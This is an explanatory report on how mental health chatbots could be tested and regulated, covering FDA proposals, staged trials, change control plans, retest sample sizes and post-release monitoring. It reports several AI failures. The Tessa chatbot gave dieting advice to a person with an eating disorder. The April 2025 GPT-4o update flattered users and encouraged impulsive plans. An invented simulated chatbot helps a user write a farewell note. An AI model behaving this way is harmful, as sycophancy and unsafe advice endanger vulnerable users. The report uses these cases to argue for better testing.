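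Only a prospective study can show whether patients get better, but the FDA suggests that not every product would need one. Medical practice gives that position some support, since nobody runs a randomised trial of each new psychiatrist. But psychiatrists mostly deliver treatments that others have already tested, and an incompetent one harms only their own patients, while a fault in a chatbot can affect every user at once. The Oxford study's results with licensing-style questions suggest that exams may also be a worse guide to chatbots than to doctors.

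Benchmarks, tests with actors and clinicians' ratings could therefore support a claim that a chatbot explains cognitive behavioural therapy accurately, but not a claim that it relieves depression. The FDA may well agree, since randomised trials are usual for digital mental health devices and the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), sees no sign that the agency wants a separate standard of evidence for generative AI.

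### What the FDA leaves open

The FDA does not say how much evidence a product would need at each point on its grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Covington points out both gaps, and adds that the paper doesn't help developers work out whether their product is a device in the first place.

The paper also sets no pass marks. If 1,000 users have a crisis, a chatbot that recognises 95% of crises in testing could miss 50 of them, and a company can't tell from the paper whether that is acceptable. Digital Health Insights notes that human clinicians don't work under a strict "three strikes" rule, so medicine has no standard number to borrow. The FDA suggests comparing a product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician. That would help only where clinicians agree, and those who rated conversations for VERA-MH often disagreed.

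Lenz's more basic criticism, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write a specification for a product whose answers vary. Device makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product must do. Lenz also thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. The FDA has also left sample sizes and endpoints to the public comments.

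It is also unclear how much of this the FDA could require under current law. Lenz thinks the ideas about testing before sale fit existing procedures, but those about monitoring afterwards may need new powers. The agency asks whether closer monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty at release, and whether developers of general-purpose models should file confidential information with it. Covington notes that the FDA took years to issue the main guidance that followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. This time the agency has already put draft guidance on its priority list.

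### Proposals closer to drug trials

In November 2025, Patricia Areán gave the FDA's advisers a sequence much closer to drug development. Her *Clinical Trails for Generative AI Menal Health Interventions* (spelling as in the original) lists seven steps: identifying a target, proof of concept, efficacy and safety, effectiveness, implementation, integration, and policy and financing. Efficacy means that a treatment works under controlled conditions, while effectiveness means that it works in ordinary use and for different kinds of people.

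Areán would run randomised trials of efficacy and effectiveness, and she suggests that a single hybrid trial could address both, which would save time. She would count harms as well as benefits. One of her measures is the number needed to harm, which is how many people must use a product for one more person to suffer a harm. If 4% of a chatbot's users have a crisis and 2% of the comparison group do, the number is 50. She would also count conversational errors and the times someone had to correct the chatbot. If the chatbot begins to interact with people in new ways after the trials, she would send it back to testing.

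IBM researchers had proposed a version with numbered phases several years earlier. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) begin with a phase 0, in which developers study users' needs, check their data and build a prototype. In phase 1 they adjust the system and find out whether people understand it. In phase 2 the intended users try it under controlled conditions, and researchers look for unexpected effects and for improvement on an intermediate measure. Phase 3 is a clinical trial, and phase 4 is monitoring for drift. Their scheme is mainly for tools that advise clinicians, so a chatbot that talks directly to patients needs more protection in the early phases than it describes. They also recommend that developers ideally not evaluate their own tools, especially in the later phases. Few of the chatbot trials so far would meet that standard.

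Phases mean different things in different schemes. The South Korean guidance described in *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* has six stages, the first two for ethics review and building datasets. Its third stage, model development, corresponds to phase 1 of a drug trial. So "phase 1" can mean giving a drug to 20 to 100 people, testing whether users understand a program, or building a model that nobody has used yet. Customers would therefore learn very little from an advertisement that a chatbot had "passed phase 2."

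Other frameworks list qualities that a product should have instead of steps to follow. The best known for mental health is READI, proposed by Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues in *Readiness Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence-Mental Health Deployment and Implementation (READI)* as a test of whether a product is ready to use. Its six criteria are safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation. *Toward Responsible Development and Evaluation of LLMs in Psychotherapy*, a policy brief on the framework (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a depression chatbot that detects suicidal users and protects their data but still falls short, because nobody has shown that it is better than no treatment and its users may use it too much. READI's weakness, as *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* points out, is that it includes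 no test procedures or benchmarks. Two companies could therefore apply it to the same chatbot and reach opposite conclusions.

The same brief describes three levels of independence that could serve as stages of release. An assistive program does simple tasks such as collecting information about symptoms, a collaborative one suggests treatments for a therapist to review, and a fully autonomous one delivers therapy alone. A company could use evidence from each level to qualify for the next. The public already uses chatbots at the third level, though, so this route would work mainly for products sold to clinics.

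*A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* accepts designs other than randomised trials, such as comparing users with similar non-users, because randomised trials are expensive and often too short or small to detect long-term harm. That is reasonable for some medical software but a poor fit for a chatbot that people choose for themselves, since lonely or distressed people may use it more, which would distort the comparison.

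### Six stages for a chatbot

The table combines these proposals into one sequence. Cells that begin with a source's name give that source's idea, and the other cells are illustrations. Simulation comes first, with SIM-VAIL as a model. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used 30 simulated profiles and scored each exchange on 13 kinds of risk.

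Drug development has no standard equivalent of the limited release. Chatbots need a limited release because some failures are too rare to show up in a trial and depend too much on real people's language to show up in a simulation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) similarly argues for examining real conversations, because small, uniform sets of test prompts can miss rare but serious failures.

| Drug phase → chatbot stage | Question | Who takes part | Supervision | Needed to go on | What stops it |
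|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies → simulation | FDA: does it perform as intended before it reaches patients? | Weilnhammer and colleagues: simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities | Clinicians check a sample of the scores | Hall Render, on the FDA's ideas: results that meet criteria fixed in advance | Any reply that helps a user to harm themselves |
| Phase 1 → first use | Park and colleagues: do people understand it, and which settings work best? | 20 to 100 adults who are not in crisis | Staff read every message the same day, and flagged ones at once | A setting that people can use for a month without trouble | A serious harm that the chatbot helped to cause |
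| Phase 2 → pilot | Park and colleagues: does it have unexpected effects on its intended users? | About 200 people, some with past suicidal thoughts | As in first use, with an emergency plan for each person | Park and colleagues: improvement on an intermediate measure | Missed crises, or more dependence than in the comparison group |
| Phase 3 → randomised trial | Areán: does it work under controlled conditions, and how many people does it harm? | 600 or more people, with few exclusions | An independent safety board, and staff who read flagged messages | A benefit over an active comparator that lasts three months | No benefit, or clearly more harm |
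| No equivalent → limited release | Areán: does it work in different populations? | Tens of thousands of people, chosen by lot | Staff read flagged messages and a random sample | No detectable rise in emergency visits | A rise in emergency visits, or a new kind of harm |
| Phase 4 → general release | Park and colleagues: does its performance drift? | Anyone | Hall Render, on the FDA's ideas: independent clinicians review samples | Areán: new kinds of interaction go back to testing | A serious fault that the maker cannot quickly fix |

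### What could replace the dose?

In phase 1, drug researchers start with a low dose and raise it until the side effects become unacceptable. A chatbot has no dose in that sense, but its maker can adjust several features that might make it more helpful or more harmful.

The closest match to a drug's dose is length of use. Stade and colleagues want engagement to be neither too high nor too low for the individual patient, though they give no figure. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use the chatbot for 10 minutes a day, 30 minutes a day or with no limit, and compare their mood, their sleep and how hard they find it to stop.

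Memory is another candidate. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation spares the user from repeating a painful story, but it may also keep returning to a false belief. DelusionEval suggests that memory may have contributed to some of the harm in its transcripts. Volunteers could use versions that remember either everything or nothing from earlier sessions.

Persona is harder to test in steps. With most drugs, side effects increase with the dose, so researchers can stop when they reach a harmful level. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment was highest with moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest. A team that started with a cold chatbot and slowly made it warmer might stop too soon or misjudge which versions were safest, so it would need to test the whole range.

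Park and colleagues suggest using phase 1 to set the threshold at which a system raises an alarm. If ten of 10,000 users were in a suicidal crisis, a sensitive setting might catch nine of them and wrongly flag 300 other people, while a strict setting might catch six and wrongly flag 30. The sensitive setting is better only if staff can respond properly to all 309 people flagged, so the right threshold depends on staff capacity as well as the software.

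Testing these features one at a time would be slow. Researchers could instead use a factorial design, spreading 90 volunteers evenly across the 18 combinations of three time limits, two memory settings and three personas. Every volunteer would then provide data on all three features, with 30 people testing each time limit, 30 testing each persona and 45 testing each memory setting. Groups of that size can reveal only large differences, but that may be enough to rule out a bad setting.

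Healthy volunteers have no good counterpart either. Many phase 1 drug trials use them because a toxic dose can harm a healthy body too. A chatbot's worst failures are more likely when the user is suicidal or losing touch with reality, so a month of conversations with healthy volunteers would reveal little about these failures. Testing must therefore rely on simulated users until the pilot, when staff can protect real people at risk.

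### One wellbeing chatbot from start to finish

Suppose a company builds a chatbot for adults under stress. US device law does not require any of these stages for such a product, so the company follows them by choice or because a future law requires it. The results below are invented.

| Stage | Time | People using the chatbot | Highest rate of a serious harm still plausible if none occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
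| Simulation | 2 months | None | Unknown |
| First use | 2 months | 90 | 3.3% |
| Pilot | 6 months | 100 in each of two runs | 3% in each run |
| Randomised trial | 12 months | 314 | 1% |
| Limited release | 8 months | 25,000 | 1 in 8,300 |

**Simulation.** The company runs 10,000 simulated conversations, which cost about $11,000 at VERA-MH's prices. In 12 of them, the chatbot helps a user who feels hopeless write a farewell note. The company changes the chatbot's instructions and runs another 10,000 conversations with new simulated users, and the fault does not recur. It could still appear in up to 1 in 3,300 similar conversations, so staff watch for it in every later stage.

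**First use.** Ninety adults use the chatbot for four weeks in the 18 combinations described above. If they write as often as Therabot's users did, they send about 840 messages a day in total, which take seven hours to read at 30 seconds each. Several people with no time limit talk to the chatbot late into the night and sleep badly, so the company limits use to 30 minutes a day.

In the **pilot**, which comes next, 200 people use either the chatbot or a mindfulness app for eight weeks. Stress falls further with the chatbot, but two of its users have a suicidal crisis and it detects only one of these crises. Staff reach the other user in time because they read all the messages. The company stops the pilot, repairs the fault, repeats the simulation and starts again with 200 new people. If the company had gone straight from benchmarks to public release, it would probably have learned of this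 fault only after a user died.

**Randomised trial.** The company wants to detect an effect size of 0.25 on stress compared with the mindfulness app. That takes 251 people in each group, or 314 if a fifth drop out, so it recruits 628. Participants use their assigned product for 12 weeks, and researchers follow them for another three months. The chatbot's advantage is small but lasts, and the safety board finds no excess harm.

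**Limited release.** Fifty thousand people sign up and agree to let researchers check their health records. Half, chosen at random, get access now, and the rest get it in six months. Park and colleagues describe a related design for hospitals, the stepped-wedge trial, in which sites start using a product at different times. With 25,000 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting a rise in emergency visits from 0.5% to 0.7%, but not a small rise in suicides. Reading every message would take about 240 people working eight-hour shifts every day, so staff now read only the flagged messages and a random 1% of the rest, about 19 hours of work a day.

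Simulation, the trials and the limited release together take 30 months. That is quick by the standards of drug development, and the company could save some time by preparing each stage while the previous one finishes. But if the underlying model were updated as often as OpenAI once updated GPT-4o, it could change about a dozen times before the chatbot reached the general public.

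## What happens to trial evidence when the software is updated?

A trial's result applies to the version of the chatbot that participants used. Once the maker changes the software, the result is only a prediction of how the new version will perform. That prediction may be very good if the maker has corrected a telephone number, but poor if it has replaced the language model that writes the replies.

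A chatbot can change several times before its trial results are published. The main results of the Kai trial came out a year after the team began collecting data, and a model updated as often as GPT-4o would have gone through about five versions in that time. A clinic that read the paper might no longer have been able to get the version that was tested.

### What can change, and who controls it

A change to any part of a chatbot can alter what users read. The table is for a maker that rents its language model from another company, as many do.

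| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Writes the replies | The supplier |
| Fine-tuning | Adapts the model to a task, such as therapy, with extra training | The maker, who may have to redo it when the base model changes |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions for every conversation | The maker |
| Memory and reference material | Supplies facts about the user or the treatment | Usually the maker, though memory also grows as people use the chatbot |
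| Safety filter | Checks messages for signs of danger | The maker, the supplier or both |

The base model is the part of the chatbot that the maker controls least. Hall Render notes that this model can affect when a chatbot refuses to answer and which content rules it follows. An update by the supplier could therefore change how the chatbot responds to users when they are most at risk, even if the maker changes nothing. For example, a chatbot that responded to a hint about suicide with a direct question during the trial might, after the update, decline to discuss the subject and give a helpline number instead.

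Performance can also drift when nobody has updated the software. For instance, when teenagers adopt new slang for self-harm, a filter starts to miss their messages. Lenz points out that US quality rules require retesting after release when a maker changes the design, so this drift would not trigger a retest.

### Tessa

Tessa was a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* describes its program as an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. Researchers tested Tessa in a randomised trial with about 700 volunteers. According to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a report on a similar chatbot, the program reduced concerns about weight and shape and showed some promise of preventing eating disorders.

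Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, says this version could give only prewritten replies because the team didn't think AI was ready for these users. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), upgraded its systems in 2022 and added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. NEDA says that nobody told it about the change and that it would have refused to allow it. Cass's chief executive says the contract covered the change.

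In May 2023, while NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder for years, asked the chatbot how it supported people with such disorders. Tessa soon recommended that she lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on losing weight can make an eating disorder worse, although many people could read the same advice without harm. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

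About 2,500 people had used Tessa, and outsiders could not tell how many had received similar advice, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The day after the closure, Fortune (2023) still repeated the creator's description of the chatbot as a program with a limited number of responses. That description was true of the version in the trial but not of the one that had answered Maxwell.

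A few dozen questions about food and weight, written by someone who understood eating disorders, would probably have revealed the fault before any user saw it. Maxwell found it in one conversation. A second randomised trial would have been slower and would have exposed more at-risk people to the advice. But it was not obvious who was responsible for retesting, because the researchers had the evidence, NEDA offered the service and Cass controlled the software.

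The change to generative AI does not explain everything that went wrong. In October 2022, NEDA forwarded a complaint that Tessa was telling people to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Cass says those lines were prewritten, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write them. A dated record of every version would have settled the dispute. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the researchers' version was not purely rule-based, because it included a proprietary algorithm. When one user told Tessa that they hated their appearance and had no friends, it replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A program can help people on average and still answer some of them badly, so even before any update, makers need to read replies as well as compare average scores.

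### The GPT-4o update

Tessa's fault would have been easy to find with the right questions. OpenAI ran many tests on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but none measured whether it flattered users or encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The update made ChatGPT do both, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

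The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's ratings, memory and more recent data. In its longer account, OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and in some cases memory made the sycophancy worse.

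The expert testers who felt uneasy about the update were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none named sycophancy as the problem. The company already had researchers studying emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but their work was not yet part of its release tests.

A direct test of sycophancy would probably have caught the fault. Testers could have sent the same few hundred messages to the old and new versions, for example from someone about to resign in a rage or someone convinced that the neighbours are spying on them. They could have counted how often each version endorsed the plan or belief. They would have needed to test the combined update, because its parts had already passed when tested separately. Running the live comparison for longer might not have helped, since people enjoyed the flattery. A trial with depression as its endpoint would have taken weeks,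 and the update was in use for only days.

OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it prominently and said too little about it in its release notes. A research team using ChatGPT in a trial that week could easily have missed that its treatment had changed. OpenAI has since promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

### How a change control plan works

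A maker must normally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can avoid reapplying for changes it can foresee by describing them in a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device. Covington dates the first plans to 2020, two years before Congress wrote them into law.

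The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, published in August 2025. They apply to all three routes to market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the rules also explain when a change still needs a new application. The details below come from the previous edition (2024), which has the same three-part plan. The example is a therapeutic chatbot for depression whose maker wants to retrain its crisis filter twice a year.

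1. The maker describes the changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, and an idea of how often it will make them. Here the only change is to retrain the filter on new messages so that it misses fewer crises.
2. The maker writes a protocol. This covers where the new data will come from, how the retraining will work, which tests the new version must pass, and how the company will install it and inform users. The pass mark might be to catch at least 95% of crises in messages the filter has never seen, with no increase in false alarms.
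3. The maker assesses the impact. It sets out the benefits and risks of each change alone, how one change affects another, and what all of them do together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device. If the maker can't fix a problem with the plan, the agency may authorise the device without it.
5. When the time comes, the maker retrains the filter and runs the tests. It compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, it must record this and leave the old filter in place.
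6. If the new version passes, the maker installs it, updates the label where necessary and keeps the records. It doesn't need to ask the FDA again.

The maker will probably need to file a new application for a significant change that is outside the plan or doesn't follow the protocol. Breaking the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could then seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

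OpenAI did not need such a plan for GPT-4o, which was not a medical device, but assessing the combined effect of changes addresses the problem OpenAI had. If Tessa had been a medical device, a plan would have been unlikely to cover its upgrade, because the upgrade replaced a limited set of answers with an unlimited one. Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use and should normally keep it to the same conditions and patients. For example, the maker of a depression chatbot could not use its plan to extend the chatbot to treating eating disorders.

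### Why open-ended text strains the plan

The guidance works best for software whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Its examples include programs that assess skin lesions, adjust ventilators and check the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. A company that retrains its skin lesion program can test the new version on photographs with known diagnoses and see whether it makes fewer mistakes.

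A change to a chatbot is harder to confine. If the maker adds "be warmer" to the system prompt, that could affect every reply, including replies to people who are suicidal or deluded, so the maker has to test more than warmth. It also has to decide which replies to "I can't see the point any more" should pass, when several might be good and clinicians may disagree about them.

The maker also can't describe a change that it doesn't know about. If it says only that its supplier will release a new model next year, the FDA can't tell what will change or which risks to examine. Hall Render asks how a plan could accommodate supplier updates, new instructions and changes to the material a chatbot consults. In an article on Behavioral Health Tech, the mental health company ieso objects that these plans can't cover improvements that a company thinks of only after watching people use its product. That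 is true, but nobody has examined the risks of those improvements, so there is a good reason to make the company ask the FDA again.

A chatbot maker could still use a plan for the parts it can measure, such as a crisis filter or a limit on session length, and submit a new application when it replaces the model. The FDA has not decided how strict to be. Arnold & Porter reports that the options in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper range from a note in the company's quality records to FDA authorisation before each change. The paper also suggests repeating a device's pre-release tests after a change, with the original results as a baseline.

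### Master files and the supplier's model

A device maker must know when its supplier has changed the model so that it can retest at the right time. The FDA's discussion paper proposes letting suppliers voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

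The FDA already does something similar for drugs. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc gives the example of a gel capsule maker that doesn't want to reveal its recipe to the drug companies it supplies. The FDA still needs the recipe to assess the drug.

A model's file could describe its design, the sources of its training data, its known failures and its results on health tests. It could also include a commitment to give notice of updates, which would be the most useful part for a maker trying to keep its trial evidence valid. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker would still have to show that its finished product was safe and effective.

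Suppliers can ignore the proposal, and Innolitics notes that the FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose". A company with a billion users has little to gain from helping a small therapy business through a review, though Innolitics thinks openness could attract medical customers. In the meantime, a chatbot maker can try to negotiate a contract that includes notice of updates, access to fixed versions and a right to audit, but a small company may not have the bargaining power to get all three.

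A maker can also test for unannounced changes. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating the same test every night would be enough to detect when a cloud supplier had switched models without notice. Nightly testing could reveal a large change quickly, but detecting a small one takes far more conversations than most makers would run in a night.

### Freezing the version

The simplest way to keep trial evidence valid is to keep selling the version used in the trial. A maker that rents its model can do this only as long as the supplier offers the old version. If the maker uses a downloadable model, it can keep a copy indefinitely.

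But freezing a chatbot also preserves its faults. Trial participants kept on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have missed the large improvement in its mental health scores by October. A frozen chatbot can also give out hotline numbers that have changed and miss new ways of getting around its filters. The ieso article adds that safe but dated products lose users to general-purpose chatbots.

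A maker could freeze the model and the therapeutic instructions while still updating the crisis filter and contact details. That would leave most of what the trial tested unchanged and let the maker fix urgent problems. It works only as long as the maker can correct the faults it finds without changing the frozen parts.

### How many conversations would a retest need?

Suppose a chatbot responds correctly in 99% of simulated crises, and the maker wants to know whether an update has lowered this to 98%. The formula for comparing two rates, given earlier for harms in trials, also works here:

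*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.99 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.02] ÷ (0.01)² ≈ 2,300

To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% after an update, a chatbot's maker needs about 2,300 conversations with each version. It should expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. In a run of 200 conversations with each, the size of one standard VERA-MH test, it would expect two failures from the old version and four from the new one, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

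| Fall in correct responses | Conversations per version | Cost per version at VERA-MH's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 95% | 280 | $310 |
| 99% to 97% | 760 | $840 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 | $2,500 |
| 99% to 98.5% | 7,700 | $8,500 |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 23,500 | $26,000 |

If the success rate falls from 99% to 98%, the number of failures doubles. On a service with a billion users, 1.5 million people a week may show signs of suicidal planning, and the fall would mean 15,000 more failures among them every week. Testing both versions would cost about $5,000, which is cheap for a chance to detect the fall, but a test of this size would miss it one time in five.

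The calculation assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If a judge model misses a fifth of the failures, each version needs about 2,900 conversations. If it also wrongly fails 2% of the good responses, each version needs about 7,900, because false failures make the real difference between versions harder to detect. A maker might save money by having clinicians check every response the judge fails. The conversations must also be varied, and a good score in simulation does not guarantee good responses to real people.

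At the FDA's meeting in November 2025, two speakers from MIT asked the agency to require companies to give independent researchers, clinicians and patients technical access to their models. Outsiders could then repeat a test after an update without waiting for the company to publish its own results.

A test that finds no significant drop in performance after an update may have been too small to detect one. A maker could instead run a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the new version is worse by less than a set margin. If both versions respond correctly 99% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the new version needs about 1,550 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of passing.

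Performance can decline gradually even if every update passes its checks. If each of ten updates lowers the rate of correct responses by 0.3 percentage points and still passes, the rate will fall from 99% to 96%. The maker should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one in the trial. The FDA asks for the same two comparisons in a change control plan. To make the comparison with the trial version, the maker must keep that version usable, or at least save its results on a set of tests that can be repeated exactly.

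### Repeating the trial

Rerunning test conversations can show that a new version still recognises crises, but not that it still relieves depression. To rule out a loss of one point on the PHQ-9, a maker would need about 565 people using each version for several weeks. A company with millions of users could quickly recruit consenting volunteers, keep half of them on the old version, and compare the two groups' symptoms. OpenAI could adapt its live comparisons for this by adding a measure of health.

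A smaller company would struggle to repeat a trial for every update. The trial of the invented wellbeing chatbot in the previous section took a year and 628 people. Repeating it for five updates a year would take 3,140 people, and each version would be out of date before its results arrived. The ieso article calls this unsustainable. Ieso sells its own mental health program and would benefit from lighter requirements, but it is right about the burden. The article also accepts that randomised trials are still the best way to find out why a treatment works.

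One compromise is a platform trial, a standing trial in which treatments can enter and leave while the comparator and the rules stay the same. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested a series of COVID-19 treatments this way. A chatbot maker could recruit continuously, give some people a mindfulness app and the others the current chatbot, and start a new group whenever it replaced the model.

Sharing a comparison group saves the most participants when the versions are tested at the same time. Detecting a two-point advantage on the PHQ-9 takes about 141 people in each group, so separate trials of four versions would need 1,128 people, while testing all four at once against one comparison group would need 705. But versions usually follow one another, and people who used the mindfulness app last spring may not be a fair comparison for people who start the chatbot in winter. In the Kai trial, students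 on the waiting list became about a point more anxious in 12 weeks. The maker would therefore need new people in the comparison group for each version, and would mainly save the time spent setting up a trial, hiring staff and forming a safety board.

Another option is to let the chatbot change during one long trial and record which version each person used. The trial would then measure the effect of the service as it is updated, much as trials of human therapy include therapists who learn as they go. The overall result would be useful to a clinic buying the service, but it could hide one bad version among several good ones. This design would also be hard to reconcile with the FDA's requirement that makers of high-risk devices test a standardised product.

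### Certifying the company

If a product changes too fast to assess, a regulator could assess the company instead. The FDA tried this in its software precertification pilot, which it launched in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Pear Therapeutics, the maker of the addiction app reSET. Under the plan, a company with a record of careful design, testing and monitoring would get quicker reviews of its products and could make some changes without a new review.

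The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It had found the approach hard to test under its existing powers and with so few products, and concluded that a new system of this kind would need a change in the law. At the November 2025 meeting, the head of a small software company asked the agency to revisit the idea, and the ieso article urges regulators to "credential companies, not static products". Nicholas Jacobson, of the Therabot team, made the more limited proposal that developers test their own models continually while the FDA audits how they do it.

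Certification might well have prevented Tessa's failure, because an auditor could have asked who approved the upgrade, who tested it and how Cass told its customer. It probably would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had expert testers, safety tests and a live comparison, and would have looked careful to an auditor. A good process makes it more likely that someone will run the right test, but a regulator still needs to see results for the product itself. An audit could reasonably replace a separate FDA review of minor updates, provided the company also had to publish its scores.

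### When to test again

At the same meeting, the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman asked how often a constantly changing chatbot should be revalidated. FDA's summary of the reply gives no interval, but it does include the view that independent bodies should do the revalidation as well as manufacturers. Diana Zuckerman, the head of a health research centre, thought evaluating such systems was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, wanted manufacturers to analyse drift before authorisation rather than later.

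It makes sense to match the test to the change and add regular checks for drift. A fixed testing interval alone would be a poor rule, because a company could make a dangerous change the day after a test. The table gives one way to combine these tests and checks for a chatbot that has already passed a randomised trial.

| What has changed | What to test before everyone gets the new version | Does the trial still count? |
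|---|---|---|
| A helpline number or the layout | Whether it works | Yes |
| The crisis filter | About 2,300 crisis conversations per version, and the rate of false alarms | Yes, if the filter is no worse than in the trial |
| The system prompt or memory | The full set of tests, including sycophancy and long conversations, and a few weeks with volunteers if the chatbot has become warmer or remembers more | Yes, if these find no new problem |
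| The base model | The full set of tests, then a randomised comparison of symptoms with the old version | Only if the comparison rules out a meaningful loss |
| The disorder, the age group, or a move from prewritten to generated replies | A new trial | No |
| Nothing that the maker knows of | The full set of tests, on a regular schedule | Yes, unless the scores fall |

If a maker changes several things at once, it should test the combination and follow the strictest row that applies. It should also keep a public, dated list of versions so that a clinician can check whether a patient is using the version tested in the trial.

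Emergencies need a separate rule, because a maker whose chatbot starts to encourage self-harm can't wait for a randomised comparison before acting. The safest repair is usually to go back to a version that has already passed, and ieso says it can always reverse its updates. A maker that rents its model can promise the same only if the supplier keeps the old version running.

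## Can monitoring after release make up for thinner evidence before it?

Monitoring after release can detect harms too rare to show up in a trial, so a regulator could reasonably rely on it for some of the safety evidence. It can't replace a trial of benefit, because a company that watches only its own users doesn't know how those users would have done without the product. Regulators in the United States and Germany already let some health software reach patients before its maker has proved it works. Germany requires a comparative study in the meantime, while the American scheme relies on data from ordinary care.

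### How surveillance works for drugs and devices

Much drug monitoring starts with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected harm. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. Device makers usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused or contributed to. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. FDA staff then look for harms that people report unusually often with one product.

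The FDA can also order a company to run a follow-up study. For some products, researchers keep a registry to follow everyone who has a particular implant or disease, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the evidence is unfavorable, the agency can add a warning, restrict who may use the product or withdraw its approval.

Spontaneous reports work best when the harm is otherwise rare and appears soon after someone uses the product. In 1999, American officials suspended the use of RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, after 15 reports of a bowel obstruction that few babies have. Heart attacks are much harder to trace to a drug, because so many people have them anyway. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Like heart attacks, suicidal crises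 among chatbot users are hard to trace to the product, because many would have happened without it.

Under-reporting is the other main weakness. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported. At that rate, 50 reports would represent about 830 cases. The regulator often doesn't know how many people used the product, so it couldn't tell whether those cases came from 10,000 users or 10 million.

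### Why few chatbot harms enter these systems

The reporting duty applies only to makers of medical devices. Companies that sell wellbeing chatbots or general assistants don't have to tell the FDA about a death, although California will require some of them to count crisis referrals. A user could send the agency a voluntary report, but few people would think of a chat app as a medical product.

A doctor can report a harm only after learning that the patient used a chatbot, and the Danish psychiatric staff described earlier did not routinely ask. Relatives may not be able to unlock the phone, or may not know which version of the chatbot wrote the messages. Slow harms, such as a person gradually seeing less of their friends, are even less likely to be reported because nobody can say exactly when they began.

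The FDA's advisers wanted clear ways for clinicians and patients to report harm from a therapeutic chatbot, according to the FDA's summary of their November 2025 meeting. For most chatbots, harm now becomes known partly through lawsuits and news stories, often long after it happens.

### What a chatbot's maker can observe

A chatbot's maker can record every message, along with the time and the version that replied, while a drug company doesn't know when a patient takes a pill. The chatbot's maker can also give a new version to a random 1% of users, compare them with everyone else, and restore the old version within hours if something goes wrong.

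Suppose a chatbot has 12 million users, and its software flags a certain kind of crisis conversation at a steady rate of one per 100,000 users a week, or about 120 a week. The standard deviation of that count is roughly its square root, or 11, so in most weeks the count would be between about 98 and 142. If an update raised the rate by a quarter, the company would expect 150. Without a change in the rate, a count that high would occur less than once in 200 weeks, so the company could probably detect the rise within a week or two. A trial of 1,000 people would be too small to detect it.

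That calculation assumes everyone already has the new version, in which case the update adds about 30 crises a week until the company acts. Releasing it to fewer users at first exposes fewer people but also produces fewer events to count. The table uses the usual formula for comparing two rates, with an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| Share of users on the new version | Events expected per week if nothing has changed | Time to detect a rise of a quarter | Time to detect a doubling |
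|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 12 | 14 weeks | 10 days |
| 50% | 60 | 5 weeks | 3 days |

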